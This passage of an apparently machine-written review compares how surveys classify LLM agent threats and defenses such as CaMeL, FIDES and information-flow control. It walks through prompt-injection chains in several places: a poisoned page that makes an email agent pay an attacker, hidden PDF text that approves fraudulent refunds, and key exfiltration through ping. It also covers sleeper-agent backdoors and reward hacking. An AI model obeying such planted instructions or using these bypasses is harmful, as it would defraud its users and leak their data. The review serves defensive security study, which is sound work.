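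The categories are still hard to apply consistently. A hidden instruction in an email might make the assistant pay the wrong account, which is a security harm, or forward a bank statement, which is a privacy harm. The type of harm depends on what the attacker wants, so one technique can belong in two cells.

The boundary between "inputs" and "both" is also unclear. Gan and colleagues reserve "both" for inputs that attackers design to exploit a weakness in the model. Jailbreaks fit that description, but they put jailbreaks under "inputs". Their section on jailbreaking also includes attacks that change the settings for generating text, which are not inputs. Poisoned databases appear under goal hijacking in one place and under backdoors in another.

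When a survey groups defenses by threat, a method that works against several threats appears several times. Gan and colleagues describe ways to detect or clean suspicious inputs under four of their ten threats: adversarial examples, goal hijacking, jailbreaking and backdoors. They also cite the same fine-tuning method, which teaches a model to prioritize some instructions over others, as a defense against both goal hijacking and jailbreaking. A developer who read only one of those two sections would not learn about the method's other use.

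### Changing the rule between threats and defenses

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) covers both the security of agents and the use of agents in cybersecurity. It criticizes earlier surveys, including TrustAgent, for listing attacks without explaining why agents are vulnerable. Its own scheme has seven families of internal threats, which come from an agent's own flaws; four of external threats, which attackers initiate; and six of interaction threats, which arise as an agent and its surroundings affect each other.

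Xu and colleagues explain the causes of each family with one main mechanism from a list of six, plus up to two that make it worse. One mechanism is the failure to separate instructions from data. Another is the extra authority an agent gains from its tools, which turns a small misinterpretation into a payment or a deleted file.

For defenses, they introduce a different rule based on where a defense acts:

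- The interface layer filters and cleans what enters the agent.
- The core layer protects memory and limits the use of tools.
- The runtime layer monitors the agent as it works and corrects it.

Each layer addresses two of the six mechanisms. In principle, a reader can find the mechanism behind a threat, look up the layer for that mechanism and go to the defenses in that layer. In practice, the headings of the defense chapter still follow the source of the threat. The table of defenses lists each method's access requirements, target threat and other features, but has no column for its layer. The chapter's text sometimes also points to a different layer from the one that the mechanism suggests:

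| Threat | Main mechanism | Layer for that mechanism | Layer in the defense chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model confuses instructions with data | Interface | Interface, with help from the core |
| Tool-calling failures | Tools amplify the agent's authority | Core | Runtime, with help from the core |
| Hallucination | The agent relies on unverified information | Interface | Core in one passage, runtime in another |

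These answers don't have to conflict, since a developer may want a check in every layer. But a reader whose agent hallucinates has to look in all of them. Defenses against internal threats are even harder to find, because Xu and colleagues divide these threats into seven families but discuss the defenses under only two headings, hallucination and fundamental capability.

The change of rule sometimes separates an attack from the defense its inventors proposed. Xu and colleagues put Red Queen, a jailbreak that hides its purpose over several messages, under external threats. Its inventors also built Red Queen Guard, which trains a model on such conversations to resist the attack. That defense appears under interaction threats, in a section on multi-turn attacks, so a reader who went from jailbreaking attacks to jailbreaking defenses would miss it.

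Other methods appear more than once. One defense tags the messages that agents write so that the next agent can tell them apart from the user's instructions. Xu and colleagues call it "LLM Marking" under external threats and "LLM Labeling" under interaction threats, citing the same paper both times. They list debate as a defense under all three sources, for reducing hallucination, detecting jailbreaks and stopping false information from spreading between agents. They also list debate as a cause of harm, because agents sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing what the others wrote.

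One advantage of sorting by layer is that a developer who knows a filter belongs to the interface layer knows where to install it, whereas the label "external threat" identifies only where the danger came from. Labeling every defense with both its layer and the source of the threat would keep this advantage and spare the reader most of the searching.

### One poisoned page in three schemes

The differences are easiest to see in an attack that passes through several parts of an agent. Suppose an email assistant follows a link in an invoice to a web page with the supplier's payment details. An attacker has added hidden text to the page, with a new account number and an instruction for any assistant to remember it. The assistant saves the number. Three weeks later, when the user asks it to pay the month's invoices, it retrieves the number from memory and sends the money to the attacker.

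*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain from a web page to a stored memory to a later tool call. It points out that a detector that examines one turn at a time cannot see both the page and the tool call. On the day of the payment, the request is harmless and the malicious page is no longer in view. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a version that begins with a message to an email agent. The experiments in *Zombie Agents* (2026) show that shortening, summarizing or ranking memories does not reliably remove malicious instructions.

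The three schemes classify the steps as follows:

| Step | TrustAgent | Inputs, model or both | Internal, external or interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the page | Brain: prompt injection | Inputs: goal hijacking | External: prompt injection, or interaction: abnormal perception |
| It saves the number | Memory: poisoning | Inputs: goal hijacking, or both: backdoor | External: backdoor and poisoning |
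| It pays the attacker | Tools: manipulation | Inputs: goal hijacking | Interaction: tool-calling failure |

TrustAgent divides the attack among three parts, none of which is the environment that the page came from. Gan and colleagues can classify the whole attack as goal hijacking, which fits their aim of handling threats that cross parts. But their category doesn't show that the attack passed through memory, which a developer needs to know to clean up afterwards.

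In the scheme by Xu and colleagues, the first step of an attack, planting content in a web page for an agent to read, can fall under either external threats or interaction threats. They put AdvWeb, which hides instructions in a page's code to make an agent buy the wrong stock, under external threats. They put EIA, which adds malicious forms to a page to collect personal data, under interaction threats. The definitions don't settle which category fits, since an outsider starts both attacks and both depend on the agent's interaction with the page.

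Filters appear at several points along the chain. TrustAgent classifies a filter as a single-model filter for the brain if it checks the page as it arrives, and as a detection method for memory if it checks the saved note when the assistant retrieves it. In Gan and colleagues' survey, the same filter could fall under goal hijacking as prompt purification or under backdoors as input purification. Xu and colleagues treat it as an interface-layer defense, but they discuss such filters separately for prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoning.

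Surveys classify RobustRAG, which generates an answer from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers, in different ways. Yu and colleagues classify it as output intervention, Gan and colleagues as input purification, and Xu and colleagues as a defense against poisoning. Readers cannot tell from these labels whether RobustRAG would stop the payment. The method relies on clean passages outnumbering poisoned ones, and the attacker's note may be the only entry about the supplier's new account. Xu and colleagues report that RobustRAG's developers see this difficulty in agents, where an attacker can arrange for every retrieved item to be malicious.

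The attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{paid} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the probabilities are 50%, 80% and 50%, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time. Halving any one of them halves the attacker's success rate, so the best place for a defense isn't necessarily where the threat entered. The formula also explains a warning by Lin and colleagues about reading test results. If researchers measure how often a malicious note takes effect once it is in memory, they leave out the first factor and overstate the success of the whole attack.

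Lin and colleagues sort attacks and defenses by the phase of memory in which they act: writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing, and forgetting or rolling back. This scheme follows the poisoned page more closely than any of the three schemes, and it includes a phase for the cleanup. However, it covers only threats that involve memory, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one work can belong to several phases.

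### The case for sorting by source

Despite these problems, TrustAgent's parts match the way engineers build and maintain a system. In a large company, one team may run the database that holds the assistant's memory while another controls the assistant's access to the bank. Each team can look up what can go wrong in its own part. Gan and colleagues reject parts as a way to sort threats, but they use a similar division when they recommend defenses against backdoors, with separate measures for the input module, the model, the tools, the memory and the output.

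Sorting by part also shows gaps in the research. Tools have only two entries, compared with 14 for the brain, which led Yu and colleagues to call for more work on tool security. A scheme that placed every prompt injection under "inputs" would not show that researchers had protected the model's text far more often than its actions.

A category can also be almost empty because most work on it is too recent for the survey to cover. Xu and colleagues describe seven defenses for tool calling, including Progent, which lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may call, and a registry that admits only approved tools. Six of the seven date from 2025, the year TrustAgent appeared, so the shortage TrustAgent showed was partly due to timing.

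Another cause is how each survey categorizes a method. Yu and colleagues list ToolEmu, which simulates an agent's tools so that researchers can observe risky behavior safely, as an evaluation. Gan and colleagues list it as a defense, among the ways to check an agent's actions against backdoors. Readers should check whether a survey has put the relevant methods under another part or under testing before concluding that a part has no protection.

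Some of the most useful defenses also depend on more than one part. *Zombie Agents* recommends recording where each memory came from and applying stricter checks to any tool call that a retrieved memory has influenced. For example, the email assistant could ask the user to confirm a payment if the account number originally came from a web page. That check uses a memory record to control a tool call, so TrustAgent would have to list it under both or leave out half of what it does. Chu's survey sorts by seven layers and adds time as a second dimension, which suits attacks like this one that cause harm weeks after entering the agent.

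## Sorting by security mechanism: the survey by Kim and colleagues

The March 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues sorts defenses by security mechanism, such as filtering text, limiting permissions or tracking where data came from. A developer who knows where a threat comes from still has to choose among such mechanisms. The survey covers 60 papers on defense methods, 51 on attack methods and 17 that deal with both or report case studies.

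They sort attacks by a different rule, which is how much access the attacker has to the agent when the attack takes place:

| Attacker | Access | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| External | Can change only outside material that the agent may read or use | Indirect prompt injection, malicious data, tool poisoning |
| User-level | Can write to the agent's input | Direct prompt injection |
| Internal | Can change components inside the agent | Model poisoning, memory poisoning |

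Unlike an injection, malicious data contains no instructions. For example, an invoice with a false account number can harm even an assistant that never obeys commands in emails.

Seven things can go wrong once an attack arrives, and these risks form a chain. Untrusted interfaces let harmful material in. The model may then follow the wrong instructions, pass data to the wrong place or hallucinate. These failures lead to leaked data, unauthorized actions or drained resources.

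The defenses fall into four categories and twelve mechanisms. The numbers show how many works Kim and colleagues list as examples of each:

| Category | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Runtime protection | Input guardrails (5), output guardrails (10), information-flow control (9), monitoring (4), human approval (1) |
| Secure by design | Privilege separation (9), formal verification (3) |
| Identity and access management | Identity management (3), access control (5), credential management (1) |
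| Component hardening | Model hardening (4), tool hardening (5) |

Credential management keeps passwords and access tokens away from the model. Tool hardening protects the tools, for example by signing their descriptions so that an attacker can't alter them unnoticed.

The four categories don't share one criterion. "Runtime" describes when a defense acts, "secure by design" describes how developers build it in, and "component hardening" describes what it protects. Access control also acts at run time, so it would fit the runtime category as well as its own. The twelve mechanisms are more consistent. The same table lists the risks they cover, so a reader worried about unsafe data flows can go straight to information-flow control and privilege separation.

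### Privilege separation: fixing the steps in advance

Kim and colleagues distinguish two directions of privilege separation. Horizontal separation gives parallel parts of a system access to different resources. For example, one agent might have access only to email and another only to the bank account it uses to pay bills. Vertical separation puts a more privileged part in charge of a less privileged one.

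The best-known vertical design separates planning from reading, as in the two-model email assistant described earlier. Willison (2023) proposed it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* for assistants that read private data. The "privileged" model plans and calls tools, while the "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model handles only references to that text, such as a variable name that stands for a summary.

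CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns this pattern into a program. The privileged model acts as a planner and sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes out all the steps in a restricted version of Python before any email has been opened. For a request to pay a supplier's latest invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Northgate Paper")
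account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to forward a bank statement, only the quarantined model reads them, and it can't forward anything. The program has no step for sending a statement, and the invoice can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still influence which planned branch the program takes. If the planner writes "pay now if the invoice is overdue, otherwise wait", a false due date can trigger the payment early.

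Separation alone doesn't protect the values that pass through the steps. If the hidden text causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, the program runs as planned and pays the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits CaMeL's developers with finding this flaw in the original pattern. A false account number would have the same effect even without hidden text.

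### Information-flow control: labeling the data

CaMeL runs the program in a custom interpreter that records which other values each value came from. In the example, `account` came from `invoice`, and `invoice` came from an outside source. A policy can then allow `pay` only when the account number comes from a trusted source, such as the user's list of suppliers. If the number comes from an email, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user to approve it.

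This goes further than deciding which tools an agent may use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing mail. An injected instruction can still put private data into a plausible email, because the sandbox doesn't check where the content came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack that used a similar gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`, which tests a network connection. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged.

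FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses labels more extensively. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data an integrity label, trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label. If the user's request is trusted and an email is not, then everything the planner writes after reading both is untrusted:

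$$T \sqcup U = U$$

For confidentiality, only people allowed to read all the sources may read the result. If the user and an accountant may read a bank statement, and the user and a supplier may read an invoice, then a text based on both is for the user alone:

$$\{\text{user, accountant}\} \cap \{\text{user, supplier}\} = \{\text{user}\}$$

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't fix the whole plan at the start. Its planner chooses one step at a time, and the email assistant might proceed as follows:

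1. The user asks the assistant to pay an invoice. FIDES labels the request trusted.
2. The assistant fetches the email. Its text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner's own context stays trusted.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model to find the account number. The answer goes into another variable, which inherits the untrusted label.
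4. The planner proposes a payment to that account. Before the payment runs, a policy engine checks two things: whether the decision to pay came from a trusted context, and whether the account number is trusted. The decision passes, but the number fails, and the payment is blocked.

A policy can be looser about other values. The payment's reference line, for example, could safely come from the email.

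Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email says. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the email contains an invoice. The planner may then read the answer, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. A choice among eight options would carry three bits.

FIDES blocks direct flows of secret data, but an observer could still infer some of that data indirectly. If the assistant pays a supplier only when the account balance is above a certain level, the payment reveals something about the balance. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter guarantee because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

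### Overhead, lost usefulness and label creep

Kim and colleagues divide information-flow control into three techniques. CaMeL, FIDES, PFI and ACE replace data with variables that the system can track. Two other methods rerun the model without some of its input to see whether the output changes. The remaining three methods rely on a model's judgment or attention to decide which inputs influenced an action. Rerunning the model takes a lot of compute, since a method that separately tested the influence of each of ten emails would need eleven runs for one decision. Variables can slow an agent down because every question to FIDES's quarantined model adds a turn.

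The techniques also offer different assurances. A program that propagates labels by fixed rules doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack, whereas a model that judges influence can be wrong. Both fall under "information-flow control", so readers can't tell from the category alone which assurance a method offers.

Kim and colleagues name lost usefulness as the main drawback of privilege separation. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. They tested CaMeL with its policies switched off, so the result reflects separation without any checks on data. Across five models, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any,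 so the researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format.

Information-flow control also suffers from label creep. Labels only become more restrictive as data mixes, so after enough steps almost everything is labeled untrusted or secret, and the policies block ordinary work. Kim and colleagues warn that this can make an agent unusable without safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels (declassification).

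This happened quickly in tests by Costa and colleagues. When they added labels and policies to a basic GPT-4o agent that reads tool results directly, its success rate on simulated banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. Many of these tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and reading the file made the whole context untrusted. FIDES, which hides such data in variables, completed 65% of the banking tasks without policy checks and 52.5% with them. The policies lowered its success rate less, but hiding the data had already made the tasks harder for the model. Hiding the data caused considerably less difficulty for o1, a stronger reasoning model.

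Better system design can slow label creep but not stop it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that passed labeled data to one another, without using a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. With five agents and tasks of twenty calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Spreading the work over more agents lowered it. But if every agent can talk to every other, the number of connections to watch is

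$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Even the best layout left some loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that declassification is necessary.

*Sightline* (2026) partly solves this problem by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call and keeping only their labels. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. This makes the agent more useful, but the labels depend on an estimate that can be wrong.

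Willison points out that users have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and that users who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. Asking the user to approve every new account number would make an assistant safer only while the user reads the requests.

### The works listed twice

Kim and colleagues' table has 59 entries for 53 named works, or 1.11 labels per work. Six works appear twice, the four systems already mentioned and two more:

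| Work | Listed under | Also listed under |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, FIDES, PFI, ACE | Information-flow control | Privilege separation |
| SAGA, authenticated delegation | Identity management | Access control |

The first four are also the only ones that track data with variables. A variable carries a label and keeps the planner from reading the text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes both uses in ACE, which plans from trusted input, runs each part in isolation and checks the plan for forbidden flows.

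The other overlap arises because access control depends on identifying the requester. When the email assistant contacts the bank, the bank first checks that the assistant's token belongs to this agent and this user, then checks whether the token allows payments. SAGA and authenticated delegation help with both steps.

Some of these overlaps disappear when works are counted by the four broad categories. SAGA and authenticated delegation stay within identity and access management, so each counts once. CaMeL, FIDES, PFI and ACE count twice because they fall under both runtime protection and secure by design. The 53 works therefore have 57 category labels, or 1.08 per work.

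Two of the works in the table, the input guardrail Prompt Guard 2 and the output guardrail AlignmentCheck, come from the same paper, on a system called LlamaFirewall. Counting papers instead of named works gives 52 papers, with an average of 1.13 labels each.

The survey's text contains more overlaps than its table. Kim and colleagues list ShieldAgent only under formal verification in the table but also discuss it as an output guardrail. They mention that FIDES, CaMeL, PFI and IsolateGPT often ask for human approval when an action would break a policy, but the table lists none of them under human approval. Adding these five labels raises the ratio to 1.21. The table lists f-secure only under privilege separation, although the title of its paper describes it as an information-flow defense. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls FIDES an access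 control mechanism, which would put it in a third row.

Even 1.21 is far below the 2.3 labels per paper in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues. The difference comes at least partly from how the two teams assigned labels. Shahriar and colleagues gave each paper every strategy that applied, while Kim and colleagues chose representative works to illustrate each mechanism. The lower number therefore doesn't mean the systems in the table by Kim and colleagues use fewer mechanisms.

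### When the double listing matters

The table sorts mechanisms rather than systems, and CaMeL's two mechanisms can run separately. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that CaMeL without policies keeps its two models but no longer checks data flows. FIDES has a similar division. In Costa and colleagues' tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with them. Hiding the data stopped most attacks and the policies stopped the rest, at least on that benchmark.

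The table lists the two mechanisms in separate rows, but *Language-Based Agent Control* treats the two-model pattern as a special case of information-flow control. If reading untrusted text restricts what a model may do next, then keeping the planner away from that text follows from the labels.

When several agents work together, keeping planners separate from untrusted text also depends on tracking information flow. Suppose a mail agent summarizes an invoice, and a coordinating agent copies the summary into its instructions to a payment agent. The payment agent's planner treats the whole message as a request from its user, including any command hidden in the invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues carried out such an attack on three agents that each ran CaMeL. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, controls information flow by sending anything derived from a tool through a separate channel that the next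 planner can't read.

The double listing inflates counts of systems. Information-flow control and privilege separation have nine entries each but contain only 14 distinct systems between them, so using the sum of 18 to measure research activity would overstate it by 29%. Across the whole table the error is only 11%, because the overlaps are concentrated in a few rows.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to what developers use. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None of the versions they examined had information-flow control, despite its nine entries. Human approval has one entry, but all three coding agents among the six used it.

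The table works well for planning because a developer wants to know which protections a design includes, and CaMeL provides both separation and flow checks. Kim and colleagues use the table this way in a case study of AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. One version checked shell commands against a list of permitted ones but looked only at the first word, so an attacker could add a destructive command after a harmless one. They recommend parsing the full command, isolating the shell, asking the user about risky commands and keeping better logs. These recommendations correspond to four different rows of the table. Kim and colleagues found information-flow control missing in three of the five vulnerabilities they studied.

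Real attacks also tend to exploit several weaknesses at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven attacks, each of which violated at least two of five security principles. All eleven involved an unsafe flow of information, and six involved excessive permissions. A developer who chose only one row would leave some of these weaknesses open.

Two rows in the table aren't necessarily two independent layers of protection. In CaMeL, the same interpreter enforces both the planned steps and the flow rules, so a bug in it could defeat both. An output guardrail that runs separately would add more protection against such a bug than the table suggests.

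### Model hardening without values

Kim and colleagues leave out work on standalone models, but they include several input guardrails designed for such models because these also work on the text that agents read. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could qualify for the same reason, especially since refusals in chat don't fully carry over to agents, but the table has no row for it.

The "model hardening" row is much narrower than its name suggests. Its four works, SecAlign, StruQ, Instruction Hierarchy and InstructionalAgent, all train a model to follow the right instructions when several conflict, so that the user's request takes priority over a command in an email, or the developer's rules over the user's request. None concerns a model's values, its honesty or what it should refuse to do.

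This matters when the harmful instruction comes from the rightful user. If a user asks the email assistant to send fake invoices to a hundred strangers, a model that has learned only whose instructions to follow would comply, unless the developer had forbidden such requests. In this classification, a guardrail, a permission or a monitor would have to stop the request. Kim and colleagues also add "contextual security" to the security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It means that the agent's context and actions stay aligned with the user's task, which assumes that the task itself is acceptable.

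Interpretability has no row either, although the survey includes one method that uses it. ControlNet examines patterns in the model's activations to decide whether to grant access to stored documents. Kim and colleagues classify it by its purpose, under access control, so a reader looking for research on model internals would probably miss it.

### Did earlier surveys cover mostly model-based defenses?

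Kim and colleagues present their classification as a correction to earlier work, writing that the surveys closest to theirs largely limit their defense categories to model-based techniques. This description mostly fits TrustAgent, one of the surveys they mean. Most of the defenses it covers train a model, use other models as filters or rewrite text. The main exceptions are AgentGuard and the topological defenses. But TrustAgent appeared in March 2025, about the same time as CaMeL and PFI and two months before FIDES, so it could hardly have covered them.

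The claim would be too strong as a description of all earlier reviews. The life-cycle survey by Wang and colleagues already had a group for system-level controls in 2025. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, from December 2025, discusses f-secure, FIDES, ACE and CaMeL, along with languages for writing permission rules. The survey by Shahriar and colleagues has sections on isolation, information-flow control and formal verification. It first appeared in October 2025, but they have since revised it, so those sections may not predate the survey by Kim and colleagues.

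Other security researchers share Kim and colleagues' broader complaint about the field. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, whose contributors include researchers at Google and NVIDIA, calls making models more robust the dominant viewpoint and argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component. Kim and colleagues' more distinctive contribution is a single table in which most rows are system-level mechanisms. Only one of the twelve rows covers training the acting model, so the table reverses the imbalance they criticize and gives readers little sense of how much research on training exists.

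## Sorting by layer and by time: Chu's survey

The table by Kim and colleagues doesn't show how long an attack takes to cause harm, so a hidden command that works at once can end up in the same rows as a false account number that sits in memory for three weeks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026, revised May 2026) makes this delay a separate dimension. Its Layered Attack Surface Model divides an agent into seven layers and crosses them with four classes of delay, for a grid of 28 cells.

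Chu objects that earlier surveys sort threats by type, such as jailbreak or injection, which doesn't show developers where to put a defense. For example, Chu places two real cases under "insecure plugin design" in a list of risks from the OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit, but they need different defenses. In one, a malicious email add-on secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker, which calls for checking add-ons before the agent loads them. In the other, text in project files could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's commands, which calls for isolating tools and marking file contents as untrusted. The objection is less fair to TrustAgent, which Chu counts among the type-based surveys even though it sorts threats by parts of the agent, such as memory and tools.

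### Seven layers and four delays

| Layer | What it covers | Typical threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The model's trained weights | Jailbreak, backdoor |
| 2. Cognitive | Plans and reasoning during a run | Hijacked plan, reward hacking |
| 3. Memory | What the agent stores and retrieves | Memory poisoning |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool calls and their results | Prompt injection through a tool result |
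| 5. Coordination | Messages between agents | Collusion, a jailbreak that spreads |
| 6. Ecosystem | Add-ons, software packages and downloaded models | Malicious add-on |
| 7. Governance | Logs, monitoring and accountability | Harm that nobody can trace, alignment drift |

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Alignment drift is when an agent's behavior gradually moves away from what its developers intended.

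The delay runs from the moment an attacker plants something harmful (the payload) to the moment it takes effect:

- **Instant:** both happen within one call to the model.
- **Session:** the payload takes effect later in the same session.
- **Cross-session:** the agent saves the payload to memory and acts on it in a later session.
- **Open-ended:** session boundaries don't limit the delay. A payload may lie dormant in the model's weights until a trigger activates it. There may also be no payload at all, as when an agent drifts because its experience is unrepresentative.

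For example, if a command hidden in an invoice makes the email assistant forward a bank statement as soon as it reads the invoice, the attack goes in the grid under layer 4 and instant.

Chu's main example of a delayed attack is a customer-service agent that receives a receipt as a PDF. Microscopic text in the file instructs the agent to remember that one customer's refunds above $500 need no verification. The agent stores the instruction and handles the ticket normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Each session's log looks routine. The attack is cross-session and belongs to layer 3, although the text entered through layer 4.

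In the third attack, someone tampers with the training of a financial adviser agent. The agent gives sound advice in tests, but after release a code string in its instructions triggers a slight bias toward certain securities. The attack is open-ended and involves layers 1 and 2. Chu put the best-known paper on such "sleeper agents", by Hubinger and colleagues, in four cells: cross-session and open-ended at layer 1, and open-ended at layers 2 and 7.

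Chu calls the grid's two dimensions orthogonal, but the coding rules tie some delays to particular layers. A paper counts as cross-session only if it involves writing to memory, which is layer 3. A dormant payload has to be in the weights or the training data, which mostly means layer 1. Some cells should therefore be nearly empty by definition, including cross-session papers in layer 1. Yet Chu lists four there, one of which is the sleeper-agent paper, whose payload is in the weights.

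### How Chu counted the papers

Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026, found 1,634 records and kept 116 papers, including 18 on defenses and 13 on benchmarks. The 116 papers have 144 cell assignments, or 1.24 per paper. This average isn't directly comparable with the labels per paper in other surveys, because a second label here can mean another layer, another delay or both. The total is 144, but the appendix lists 26 papers in two cells and two in three, which would make 146. It lists no papers in four cells, although a worked example in the same appendix puts the sleeper-agent paper in four.

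In the grid below, a dagger marks a cell for which Chu lists no defense.

| Layer | Instant | Session | Cross-session | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | 13 | 9† | 4† | 6† |
| 2. Cognitive | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3† |
| 5. Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1† |
| 6. Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1† | 0† |
| 7. Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

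Chu assigned all the papers to the grid alone and didn't measure agreement with a second coder (kappa). To estimate the uncertainty, Chu reassigned the eight least certain papers and randomly varied the sample and the codes thousands of times. These checks cover scattered errors, but they can't show whether Chu consistently read a rule differently from how others would, a limitation Chu acknowledges.

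Two of the rules also affect the results in opposite directions. When a paper was ambiguous, Chu chose the lower layer and the shorter delay, which moved papers out of the upper, slow part of the grid. But Chu also included 26 recent preprints with few citations because they dealt with thinly covered cells, which added papers to those cells. The grid therefore shows only roughly how the literature is distributed.

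### The four findings

Chu's first finding is that layers 5 to 7 have only nine cross-session and open-ended assignments, or 6.3% of the total, although this region contains the most severe threats. The low share is fairly robust, since it stayed below 9% in the random variations. It doesn't show that researchers particularly neglect this combination, however. Layers 5 to 7 have 38 assignments at any delay, and the two slow classes have 39 at any layer. If layer and delay were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

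$$\frac{38 \times 39}{144} \approx 10.3$$

which is close to the actual nine. Researchers have written little about the upper layers and little about slow attacks, and the region is sparse for both reasons.

The zero at layer 6 is partly due to how Chu classified the papers. The survey's chapter on that layer describes developers downloading models with dormant backdoors from public hubs, a case that fits the open-ended class. Counting three such papers at layer 6 as well would raise the region's share to about 8%.

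The claim about severity has weaker support. Chu's three examples are covert collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and misalignment. But memory corruption belongs to layer 3, and Chu's list of recommended defenses places covert collusion at the two shorter delays, so only misalignment clearly falls in the region.

The second finding is that every attack at layer 4 happens because the agent treats tool results as authoritative, although outside content is the least trusted source of instructions. Chu concludes that any good defense at this layer must put a trust label on tool results, as information-flow control does. This explains prompt injection well, but Chu's chapter on layer 4 also covers attacks that don't need a deceptive tool result. In "capability creep", an agent gains too much access through a series of individually authorized calls. In another group of attacks,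 people use agents to break into someone else's software. Elsewhere Chu makes the more defensible claim that "nearly all" layer 4 attacks share the same cause.

The third finding is that seven cells have no defense, and three of them contain documented attacks. The fourth is that none of ten agent-security benchmarks tests cross-session or open-ended threats, so nobody can measure progress against them. However, Chu also describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight kinds of backdoor attack, and assigns it to the open-ended class. BackdoorLLM tests language models, so the fourth finding holds only for benchmarks of whole agents.

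### Fifteen types of defense

Chu listed fifteen defense types before classifying any defense papers, which guards against fitting the categories to the sample. Someone who invents categories after reading the papers can make every paper fit and leave no category empty. With a list fixed in advance, a paper that doesn't fit shows that the list is incomplete, and an empty category shows a type of defense that researchers haven't tried.

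The sample is too small to benefit much from this precaution. Chu reports 18 defense papers in the methods chapter but 15 in the chapter on defenses, where he or she adds that each of the 15 types happened to have one representative paper. With about one paper per type, the counts can't show which types attract the most research, and the taxonomy hardly groups the papers.

The list also differs from the table of defenses that Chu built from it. The first column below gives the types on the list, and the others show what the table contains:

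| Type on the list | Entry in the table | Layers | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time alignment | Safety training | 1 | Instant |
| Adversarial hardening | Fine-tuning on attacks | 1 | Instant |
| Input and output classification | Input and output filters | 1, 4 | Instant |
| Pattern-based detection | Prompt-injection detectors | 4 | Instant, session |
| Execution isolation | Sandboxing | 4, 6 | Instant, session |
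| Access control | Memory access control | 3 | Instant to cross-session |
| Agreement between several sources | Memory consensus checks | 3 | Instant to cross-session |
| Enforcement of fixed rules | Rules for memory updates | 3 | Cross-session, open-ended |
| Cryptographic authentication | Authentication between agents | 5 | Instant, session |
| Detection of unusual behavior | Collusion detection | 5 | Session, cross-session |
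| Interpretability-based monitoring | Interpretability tools | 2, 7 | All four |
| Supply-chain checks | Signed code for add-ons | 6 | Instant |
| Auditing by several models | – | – | – |
| Formal policy enforcement | – | – | – |
| Regulation and audit | – | – | – |
| – | Inventory of an agent's components | 6 | Instant, session |
| – | Long-term behavioral monitoring | 2, 7 | Cross-session, open-ended |
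| – | Human approval | 4, 7 | Instant to cross-session |

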